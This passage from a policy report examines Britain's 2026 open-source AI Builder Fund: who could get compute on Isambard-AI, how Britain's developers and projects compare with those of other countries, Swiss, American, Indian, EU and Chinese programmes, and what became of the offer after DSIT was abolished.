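Few kinds of organisation are excluded from the ordinary routes. UKRI accepts businesses, universities, NHS bodies, charities and other non-profits on Gateway. Informal teams and students without a contract are excluded, so they had the most to gain from a special scheme. They could form a company quickly and cheaply, but it would then be subject to the cost-sharing rules.

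The government couldn't have got these teams onto Isambard-AI just by relaxing UKRI's rules. The *Access Terms* are a contract between the University of Bristol and the user's employer or university, which must cover Bristol against legal claims arising from the work. An informal team has no organisation to sign it. BriCS also requires students to leave the service when they leave their university, so a team of final-year students who won an award in June could have lost their accounts that summer.

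The graduates could get around this if a lecturer led the project and the university gave them visiting or honorary status, which BriCS accepts. A charity that supports open-source software could perhaps act as the legal host for several teams at once. i.AI could have arranged something like this for all the winners, which would have helped a team with no organisation far more than a larger award.

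#### Help with the work

Mentoring is the part of the offer most clearly missing from the ordinary routes. BriCS publishes detailed guides, but its staff don't install software for users or help them run it. BriCS's *Applying for Access* describes Gateway and Rapid Access as first projects, in which teams move their software to the machine, test it and learn to use more chips at once. A team new to supercomputers could spend much of a three-month award on this work.

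i.AI's mentors should be good at the next steps after a hackathon, such as testing a tool with real users. It is less clear that they could explain why a training job keeps failing on a supercomputer. The cloud scheme of July 2026 dealt with this problem directly by offering specialist software engineers from the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, to any project that needed them. Most hackathon teams would probably get more out of a few weeks with such an engineer than out of another 10,000 GPU-hours.

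## How Britain's aim compares with other countries

The government never said how it would measure whether Britain had become the first choice for open-source AI builders. Britain ranks third in the world for popular open-source AI projects, has fewer open-source contributors than Germany or India, and has no leading open model. Several other governments spend far more than the Builder Fund is worth, though mostly on different things.

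### Developers

OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* found that 38,325 developers in the UK had contributed to open source as of the first quarter of 2026, up 7.0% in a year. India had 50,054, up 19.4%, and Germany had 49,077, up 8.3%. Britain's growth was the slowest of the seven countries with data. Germany also has more contributors per million people, about 590 to Britain's 550.

A contributor is someone who has had at least one change accepted into a project with more than 1,000 stars (users' public bookmarks) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The investment firm Runa Capital collects the data and works out each person's country from the location on their profile. The projects include all kinds of software, so the total doesn't show how many contributors work on AI. The count also leaves out anyone whose profile gives no location and anyone who works only on less popular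 projects. For example, the Codeborough team's work on its hackathon project wouldn't count until the project had more than 1,000 stars.

OpenUK still describes Britain as Europe's leader in open source because Britain has 5.5 million GitHub accounts, equal to 7.9% of the population. The number of accounts is weak evidence for this claim, because anyone can open one in a few minutes and Britain has over 140 accounts for every contributor.

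The trend among the most active contributors is more encouraging. The number of UK contributors with at least 1,000 changes rose from 654 in late 2022 to 1,043 in early 2026. Projects depend heavily on these people, especially maintainers, who spend years reviewing other people's changes and fixing security flaws. OpenUK cites a 2024 Tidelift survey in which about 60% of maintainers were unpaid. The share of maintainers under 26 had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 10%, which is a decent argument for the Dev Board's age limit.

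Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a government body, provided most of the 2025 funding for Rustls, one of Britain's most successful open-source projects. Joe Birr-Pixton, from Cambridge, started Rustls, software that encrypts internet connections, as a weekend hobby in 2016. By 2023 he could leave his job to work on it full time. An estimated 200,000 software projects now rely on it. The Builder Fund could not have paid for his full-time work because it can't cover wages.

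The word "destination" also suggests people who move to Britain, but OpenUK's count doesn't separate new arrivals from long-term residents. Rohit Ghumare is one developer who did move, on a Global Talent visa. In February 2026 he started Agentmemory, which gives AI coding tools a record of their earlier sessions, and it gained over 25,000 stars within five months. OpenUK reports that London's open-source community gave him a professional network before he had settled. His software runs on a developer's own machine, so the visa and the community probably helped him more than a supercomputer would have.

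### Projects, models and use

Britain does better on AI projects than on developers. In July 2026 OpenUK counted 161 British AI projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, behind 1,131 in the United States and 685 in China. Germany had 125, France 85 and India 67. The American lead is much smaller when adjusted for population, with about 3.3 projects per million people to Britain's 2.3. A second count in OpenUK's report puts the British total at 184, up from 83 three years earlier, when Britain trailed Germany.

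The ranking is uncertain. The first count covers only the 2,279 projects that OpenUK could assign to a country, while the second includes 4,806 projects worldwide. Chinese developers also use GitHub less than others do, so China's total is probably too low. Stars measure attention rather than use. For example, a project called Superpowers has nearly 249,000 stars but only 36 contributors.

Britain is also third in software for AI agents, the kind of application that entrants to the June hackathon were asked to build. It has 27 of the 591 projects with a known location, against 265 for the United States and 126 for China. Singapore, with less than a tenth of Britain's population, has 17. This ranking could change quickly, because 37% of all agent projects were less than a year old.

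Models are harder to compare because developers mostly publish them on a different website, Hugging Face, which doesn't hold data on where they come from. Britain has some small model companies, such as Locai Labs in London, which takes open-weight models from China or Nvidia and trains them further on British law, culture and languages. When it found hardly any written conversations in Welsh to train on, it generated some from translated subtitles. It publishes the finished models and the training data it creates, but it isn't trying to match the leading models.

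The most heavily used open models are Chinese. Mozilla looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and found that eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Demand for open models is fairly weak in Britain's region, Western Europe. It and South America were the only regions in Mozilla's survey where more developers used closed models than open ones.

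A small model can be widely used. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 253 million downloads, helps software to search text and has only 22.7 million parameters. Many of those downloads are automatic, because a system may fetch the model again whenever somebody rebuilds the system, but they also show how many systems depend on the model. Training a model that small would take a tiny part of one Builder Fund award. It is harder to make one that thousands of other developers choose to build into their own software.

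### What other governments pay for

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, presented the Builder Fund as part of a movement of medium-sized countries towards open-source AI. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, listed it alongside the EU's new open-source policy and Canada's national AI strategy, which came out on the same day as the fund. The comparison is generous to Britain, because it puts half a million pounds' worth of computing time beside a European package worth billions. Mozilla's foundation also provided the Builder Pack's £10,000 stipend, which gave Surman a reason to present the fund favourably.

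Some governments pay one organisation to build a national model that anyone can use. Others divide computing time among many projects, as the Builder Fund does. The table shows both approaches, along with the EU's broader package for open-source software.

| Programme | What it supports | Amount | Who receives it | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Builder Fund | many small projects | 160,000 GPU-hours; 10,000 to 20,000 each | selected teams from one hackathon | none in the announcements |
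| Switzerland: small grants | many small projects | up to 32,000 GPU-hours each | teams with a member at a Swiss academic institution | teams must aim for open-science results |
| Switzerland: large grants | major research projects | over 500,000 GPU-hours each; 8.5 million in the third round | teams led by a senior researcher at a Swiss public institution | openness is one of several criteria |
| Switzerland: Apertus | national model | over 6 million GPU-hours for the main training run | public research institutions | weights, code and details of the data are public |
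| US: OMAI | national models for science | $152 million over five years, including $75 million of public money | Allen Institute for AI | models must be fully open |
| India: Sarvam | national model | $50 million budget | one company | proprietary licence at launch, opened weeks later |
| EU: open-source package | maintenance, public-sector use and new software | €2 billion or €3 billion, depending on the account | public bodies, developers and companies | the strategy is not binding |

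The British and Swiss GPU-hours are directly comparable because both countries' machines use Nvidia's GH200 chip. The other amounts are in money, which can also pay for staff and equipment. If the Americans spent their whole $75 million on renting H100s at the price actually paid in October, they would get about 27 million GPU-hours, roughly 170 times what the Builder Fund offers. The Indian figure is the budget for building the models, and it's unclear how much of it the state paid.

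#### Switzerland

The Swiss small grants are the closest match to the Builder Fund, though the largest is 60% bigger than the fund's largest award. The Swiss AI Initiative accepts applications at any time and reviews them monthly (*Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration*, 2026), whereas British teams that missed the June hackathon had no later opportunity to seek an award from the fund.

The Swiss rules are stricter about who can apply. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, even a small grant requires a key team member at a Swiss academic institution, so a group of friends with jobs in ordinary companies could not apply alone. The Builder Fund invited such people, though UKRI's eligibility checks might still have excluded them.

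Switzerland, which has about an eighth of Britain's population, planned to give out 10 to 20 million GPU-hours for 2026. Most of them go to large research projects, so the total isn't fairly comparable with the Builder Fund, which is at most a sixtieth of the size. The EPFL AI Center reports that the third round of large grants alone took 8.5 million GPU-hours. The British equivalent of those grants is AIRR's Open Access route, which offered 8 million.

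Britain therefore has plenty of public computing power for AI by Swiss standards, and the two countries differ mainly in what they ask for in return. Swiss applicants are expected to produce models, code or data that others can use, and open science is one of the criteria for choosing among large projects. Isambard-AI's terms require users to share useful results, but UKRI didn't choose projects for their openness. Swiss law also makes open source the default for publicly funded code, as Amanda Brock of OpenUK pointed out in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit*.

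The Swiss paid for people as well as computing power. The Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* says the programme began in December 2023 with over 10 million GPU-hours and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped fund Apertus, says the computing time also covered other specialist models.

#### The United States and India

The American project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), pays the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build fully open models for scientists. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. GeekWire reports that the funding lasts five years, long enough to hire a team and improve a model several times. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the first of the new computers were running.

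India's experience shows why funders should settle the licence at the start. In April 2025 the government chose the company Sarvam to build a national model and gave it dedicated public computing time. Sarvam launched two models at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and called them open source, but Brock told Computer Weekly that the licence was proprietary. A few weeks later, according to OpenUK, the company released them under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. The Builder Fund's announcements did not specify a licence for any team's work.

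These countries also have schemes that share computing power more widely. The US National AI Research Resource gives computing time to researchers and teachers, and India's government subsidises GPUs for startups and researchers. The EU's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with technical help for startups and other users. These schemes are best compared with AIRR as a whole, because they serve AI developers in general rather than a few hackathon winners. The EU also plans up to five much larger "Gigafactories" and an investment facility of about €20 billion.

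#### The EU's Open Source Strategy

The European Commission published its Open Source Strategy on 3 June 2026, a week before Narayan announced the Builder Fund. The strategy covers all open-source software, not only AI, and the Commission sees such software as a way to depend less on foreign technology companies. The Commission promises three things that the British offer did not include: money for widely used software that other programs rely on, a network of open-source offices across public administrations, and published measures of progress.

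Sachiko Muto chairs OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology in European policy. Writing for OpenUK, she calls the strategy the most serious of its kind in nearly twenty years, mainly because it addresses maintainers as well as users. She puts funding across the wider package of laws and policies at about €2 billion, while OpenUK's summary gives €3 billion. Either sum is thousands of times the Builder Fund's value, but it has to serve 27 countries.

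Muto also explains why the money may achieve less than promised. Italy, France and the Netherlands already tell public bodies to choose open source unless they have a good reason not to, but officials often use that exception. A study she worked on found open-source policies in nearly all of the 16 digitally advanced countries it covered, with very uneven results. The new strategy is not binding. The laws that could force public bodies to change what they buy were still under negotiation in July, and she expected the fight over one of them to last well into 2027.

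Britain could do something similar at little cost by asking departments and councils to consider open-source tools whenever they buy software. That might help a team like Codeborough more than GPU-hours would, because its likely customers are all public bodies.

#### China

China's policy mostly sets a direction, so it has no single budget to put in the table. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of China's push for technological independence, and the country set up a national foundation, Open Atom, to look after projects. Private companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot built the models. They also had business reasons to give them away, since a free model is a quick way to win users abroad. It is hard to know how much they would have released without state encouragement.

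By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times, nearly twice as often as Meta's Llama, according to Mozilla figures that OpenUK quotes. But the Chinese plan published in late 2025 puts more emphasis on making money from models, and Alibaba has kept its newest flagship, Qwen 3.7, closed. Moonshot, however, released Kimi K3 openly in July, the same month that President Xi Jinping repeated his support for open source.

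### The case for a national model

Switzerland's Apertus offers the best evidence on what a medium-sized country gets from building its own open model. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, counts more than four million downloads in its first year, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred adapted versions (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). These figures are tiny compared with Qwen's, but some of the users needed exactly what Apertus provides.

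The canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, is one of them. It uses Apertus to translate administrative documents that are too sensitive to send to a commercial service. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. About 40% of the model's training data is in languages other than English. Artificialy, a local AI company, often prefers Apertus to other models for translating between Switzerland's national languages. The national supercomputing centre also describes a newsroom in Basel that runs Apertus on its own machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026).

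Full openness mattered to AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. A country that trains its own model also gains engineers with knowledge that is rare outside large companies. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* calls the training of a 70-billion-parameter model a first for academia.

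The main argument against Apertus is its quality. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The July 2026 update, Apertus 1.5, improved its reasoning and added images and audio, but it is still weaker than other open models at multi-step tasks. Liip, a Zurich software agency, had not used it for any client by September. Openness accounts for part of the gap, because the developers avoid data that they cannot disclose or have no right to use.

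The other problem is that Apertus takes a large share of Switzerland's public computing power, and Lavrovsky admits that people disagree about whether it should. The main training run alone used 38 times as many GPU-hours as the whole Builder Fund, and the model needs regular updates to stay useful.

Britain can also use other countries' models without paying for them. A British team has the same right to build on Apertus as a Swiss one, and *Introducing Olmicro* describes five more fully open models, released by the Allen Institute in November, that are small enough to study on modest hardware. Relying on others is risky because they may stop, as Alibaba's decision shows. But the Swiss team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027 and the American funding lasts for years, so a similar British model would add much less than the first one did. Even for Welsh, Locai Labs could adapt an existing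 model instead of training one from scratch.

### The case for many small projects

A good model still needs software around it, and small teams can write that software. Liip tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about Zurich and is quite similar to Codeborough. One wrong answer about the city's population came partly from the search software, which had retrieved an out-of-date source, so a better model would not necessarily have fixed it.

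Mozilla found the same weakness more generally. Open models reach real use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools rather than to the models' abilities. Britain is already fairly strong in tools and agents, so public support for them would build on existing strength. It would also be cheap enough for the government to try many ideas and drop the ones that fail.

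A country can't easily cite a dozen modest tools, built with small awards, as proof that it leads the world. The useful ones also need years of maintenance, as Rustls did, and awards of computing time don't cover that. Switzerland avoids part of this problem by funding both kinds of work on the same supercomputer. Its national centre has also launched a service that runs Apertus for Swiss academics, so they can build on the model without hosting it themselves.

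Small projects look like the better use of Britain's limited budget, because good open models are already free and tools that make them useful are scarce. But the Swiss scheme is better designed than the Builder Fund. It accepts applications all year, asks for open results and offers slightly larger awards. AIRR's Gateway route already has most of what such a scheme needs, so UKRI could copy the rest by reserving some of its computing hours for projects that promise to publish their work.

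## From July to December 2026: a new government and the fate of the offer

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026, less than six weeks after Narayan announced the Builder Fund. By the next morning he had abolished DSIT, the department that was supposed to deliver the offer. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates Burnham's arrival to 21 July, but Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026), published that day, places Burnham's speech outside Downing Street the day before. Narayan kept responsibility for AI and rose from junior minister to a seat at cabinet meetings.

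### What became of the Builder Pack

It is unclear how much of the Builder Pack had reached the teams by December. The table shows how far along each part was when Alford described it on 19 June, and who took it over after the change of government.

| Part | Position on 19 June | In charge before 20 July | In charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | applications open | DSIT and UKRI | probably the new business and science department, with UKRI |
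| Mentoring | applications open | i.AI, part of DSIT | i.AI, whose new department is unclear |
| Stipend | "Stipend support distributed" | Mozilla's foundation, with i.AI | the same |
| Dev Board | "coming soon" | Narayan and DSIT | Narayan, probably with the Cabinet Office |

The stipend may have been the first part to arrive, although teams could still apply for the mentoring that decided who would share it.

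If UKRI applied its usual three-month limit, any team that started using its computing time in the summer has probably finished and would now need somewhere else to run its tool.

UKRI holds figures on which teams it found eligible, how many GPU-hours each received and how many each used. These would show how well the fund worked. The hours used would be especially useful to know because fine-tuning takes so few. If eight teams each received 20,000 GPU-hours and used 2,000, nine-tenths of the computing time they were given would have gone unused.

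The UK government promised that the Dev Board would hold its roundtables "over 2026", so Narayan has until the end of December. His promotion could help the board, because its members would advise someone who can raise their ideas with the whole cabinet, but it also leaves him much less time for the board's ten young developers.

### Who took over DSIT's work

Burnham divided most of DSIT's work among three departments, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. The business department took science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department took online safety and the Government Digital Service, which modernises public services.

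Narayan works in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, and leads a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister for personal reasons. The reporting lines are a little odd, because the taskforce reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service while its chair reports directly to the prime minister, according to the announcement of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The government hopes to repeat the success of the Vaccines Taskforce, which Vallance helped to lead during the pandemic. The Vaccines Taskforce had one urgent and fairly clear job, whereas the AI Taskforce is supposed to improve public services and raise growth across the country.

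AIRR seems to have gone to BIST. The fact sheet leaves it out, but the current version of the *Cloud access call* makes BIST responsible for notifying applicants and learning from the results. But DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for the next AIRR supercomputer, still gave DSIT control over who could use the machine, even after the notice was updated on 29 July. It also left the final choice of site to DSIT's secretary of state, a post that no longer existed.

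i.AI is harder to place. It had been part of the Government Digital Service since January 2025, according to its official page, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. If it stayed there, it now belongs to the culture department. But helping officials to use AI is most of what i.AI does, and that responsibility went to the Cabinet Office, where i.AI had been until 2024. The answer matters to the hackathon teams because their mentors' new managers may have different priorities from the people who made the offer.

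Two weeks after the abolition, ministers had still not announced who was responsible for what, and MPs on the Commons science committee said it was unclear where DSIT's staff would go. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that the committee had written to three secretaries of state about it. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had warned of "more uncertainty" and "a loss of focus", arguing that DSIT had finally recovered from earlier reorganisations and would now have to go through another.

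Outside organisations had the same trouble. BCS, the professional body for IT, launched a government-backed group on AI auditing in the week of the reshuffle without knowing which department would oversee it (Penketh, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*). Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow, nevertheless welcomed a cabinet-level AI minister as "overdue recognition" of the subject's importance.

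Large programmes usually survive a reorganisation because they have budgets, contracts and staff whose jobs depend on them. The Builder Pack had little of this, so a few officials could easily have dropped it while they waited to learn which department they worked for. But the compute may well have gone ahead as planned, because UKRI wasn't abolished, the supercomputers kept running and the fund needed no new money. The mentoring and the Dev Board were at greater risk because they depended on people in DSIT.

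### Two university labs

On 23 June, four days after Alford's post, the government announced up to £60 million over six years for two university AI labs. That is 120 times the official value of the Builder Fund.

University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. It aims to develop open-source AI that runs on "widely available hardware", which could include home computers, according to *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will look for ways to train AI without vast data centres. UKRI also expects BOLD to turn its discoveries into open-source tools.

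SOFAIR will work on new architectures, the ways a model's calculations fit together. David Barber, who leads it, says current systems often share similar architectures and still make basic mistakes. He wants new ideas from fields such as mathematics, statistics and neuroscience.

If the lab succeeds, it could help small developers more than any award of GPU-hours, because an architecture that needed much less memory would help everyone who downloaded the result. But fundamental research often fails, and SOFAIR would have to make progress faster than small models are already improving.

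UKRI committed about £8 million to each lab at first and made the remaining £44 million or so conditional on an assessment in autumn 2026. The labs also get computing time worth "tens of millions of pounds". At the Builder Fund's rate, even £20 million would buy 6.4 million GPU-hours, forty times the size of the fund.

Independent developers can't apply for any of this unless they join one of the labs as a student or employee. Each lab has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, which is up to £200,000 per student, or twenty times the Builder Pack's total cash stipend.

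Neither announcement defines "open source" or specifies a licence. The labs' work will also be quite different from that of the national Open-Source AI Lab that the Tony Blair Institute proposed in March. The institute wanted engineers to adapt existing models for public services, which would have been much closer to what the hackathon teams were doing.

### Cloud computing and the next supercomputer

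AIRR's cloud scheme offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in computing time, but took applications for only one week, from 17 to 24 July. Companies that started their applications under DSIT therefore had to finish them under BIST. The call opened on the day the Open Access route closed, according to the update history of *AI Research Resource* (2025), AIRR's official page.

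Applicants had to be registered UK businesses, which excluded informal teams. Officials scored each application on its benefit to Britain, its chance of producing a breakthrough, the difference free compute would make, and the team's readiness to use it. Most weekend prototypes would probably have lost marks on readiness. Applicants earned no separate marks for publishing their results. An open-source company could argue that sharing its work would benefit the country, but a company that kept everything secret could score just as well.

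The scheme has a much better plan for learning from its results than the Builder Fund did. Outside evaluators will survey and interview both successful and unsuccessful applicants. If too many companies applied, BIST was to remove the weaker applications and draw lots among the rest. Because the companies receiving compute would then be chosen at random, any later difference between them and the others in the draw would be decent evidence of what the compute achieved, though twenty projects is a small sample.

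Developers who need public computing power for longer will have to wait for the £750 million supercomputer. DSIT expected the first part to open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year. The budget sets aside £150 million for the promised purchase of new chips, £250 million for other specialised hardware, and £350 million for established hardware and the data centre.

The design suits open-source developers fairly well. It should handle "large-scale inference and agentic workflows", which is close to what the hackathon teams built on their borrowed desktop machines. But the notice describes AIRR's users as researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies, so a group of friends without an organisation would still be left out.

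This computing power would do little to solve the problem OpenUK raised in July, which is how to maintain open-source projects over the long term. Cloud credits expire, and projects still need people to review volunteers' changes and fix security flaws. Amanda Brock has proposed a British foundation, modelled on the Linux Foundation, to look after such projects.

### The government as a customer

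Burnham had spoken in Downing Street of "using public procurement to back British industry". On 31 August his chancellor, John Healey, launched the first competitions in a scheme to do this for AI. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) put the scheme at £100 million. It had grown to £180 million by 2 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

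Sovereign AI, the programme behind the £500 million investment fund, runs the scheme. A department sets out a problem and companies compete to solve it. The winners receive contracts to develop their technology and test it in real conditions, and they keep the intellectual property. The government can pay part of the money upfront, which helps young companies without cash reserves. Unlike an award of GPU-hours, a contract gives a company money for wages and its first customer.

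The first four competitions covered NHS productivity, more efficient computing, AI for the armed forces, and testing the security of AI agents. Among the hackathon projects, only WaitWise clearly fits one of them, and there was no obvious place for a tool that finds libraries or claims grants for shops. HM Treasury wanted NHS systems that "automate workflows, coordinate care and support decision-making", and WaitWise was built to find patients who get lost between departments. But the scheme was for startups and other small companies whose technology had "moved beyond early research", so the team would have needed a company and probably a much more developed product.

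The government announced the first two winners on 2 December. Their contracts total £5.1 million, less than 3% of the scheme.

Arondite, a defence company, won £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch AI models without replacing the systems around them. The Cabinet Office describes the work as "open, secure and modular". "Open" here seems to mean the forces can choose models from many suppliers, which is useful but different from open source.

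Doubleword's £2 million contract has much more to do with open models. Over 18 months, the company will give the government access to leading open-weight models running on computers in Britain. It tripled its efficiency in earlier work on Isambard-AI and now aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

This could help open-source developers indirectly. To adopt a tool built on an open model, a department needs somewhere to run the model, and few have suitable machines. A shared service would remove that obstacle. It might also solve the hosting problem for a hackathon project, if the government let outside teams connect their tools and extended the service to councils. The announced access is for "government", which may well mean central departments only.

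Doubleword also shows what free computing time can lead to. Sovereign AI gave it time on Isambard-AI in the spring, and by December it had a government contract worth four times the whole Builder Fund. The company had advantages that few hackathon teams have, since university researchers founded it in 2021 and it sells something that every large user of AI needs. But the order of events is a good model for a small scheme. Developers first get computing time to prove that an idea works, and then a public body pays to use it.

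Doubleword keeps the intellectual property in the software it writes, so it can presumably decide whether to publish it. The state is therefore paying for the use of open models, but this may not produce any new open-source software.

### Dependence on American technology

Ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools rely on American models, according to a November finding. This is awkward for a government that often talks about British control of AI, although any tool that runs on a downloaded open-weight model would keep working if its American supplier withdrew.

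Computer Weekly reported differing views on how likely such a withdrawal is. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, warned that President Trump could shut down much of the British government's work by cutting off American IT systems. It cited the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, was "highly sceptical" that Washington would do this to Britain or the rest of Europe.

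Access to data is a more ordinary concern. Under the US Cloud Act, American authorities can request data from companies under American jurisdiction wherever they store it, and the company doesn't have to tell the customer. DSIT told Parliament in March 2026 that it had made no central assessment of what the law meant for British government data.

If a department runs an open model on an American company's cloud service, its files are still within reach of the Cloud Act, even if the servers are in London. To avoid this, the department needs both an open model and a computer that a British organisation owns and runs, such as Isambard-AI. For sensitive work, the promise of British infrastructure in Doubleword's contract is therefore as important as the choice of model.

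The Alan Turing Institute has proposed a British open-weight model, which Britain could train on Isambard-AI. A training run as long as the one for Switzerland's largest Apertus model would occupy the whole machine for about six and a half weeks. Finding the engineers would be harder. Running existing open-weight models on British computers would give the government most of the benefit sooner and more cheaply.

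### The October speech

Narayan's emphasis had changed by the autumn. In June he had said that Britain had "always chosen to open up new technologies, not close them down". At Imperial College London on 12 October, he called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority". He now presented openly distributed models as a difficulty because they made it "impossible to be an isolated island", according to the official transcript, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

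He reasoned that open models cross borders, so he looked to international agreement. He said AI would be a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and that the AI Security Institute would help shape technical standards.

He also wanted a state with enough expertise to enforce its rules. He compared the present with the early Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but had nobody to enforce them. In 1833 the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

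The speech was about safety, so its focus on danger is weak evidence that he had lost enthusiasm for open source. But other decisions also shifted the focus towards security. Burnham brought the AI Security Institute into the centre of government, two of the first four procurement competitions were about defence or security, and about 60% of the money in the first two contracts went to defence.

The government also continued to support open models. Doubleword won its contract seven weeks after the speech, and Narayan praised the company for making AI more accessible and affordable. A government can worry about the most powerful open models and still pay for useful services built on ordinary ones.

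How any new law affects small developers will depend largely on whom it makes responsible for a model. Rules for companies that release the most powerful models would hardly affect Codeborough, which runs somebody else's model unchanged. But if the rules covered everyone who publishes a fine-tuned model, they would add paperwork and legal risk to the kind of work the Builder Fund is best suited to support.
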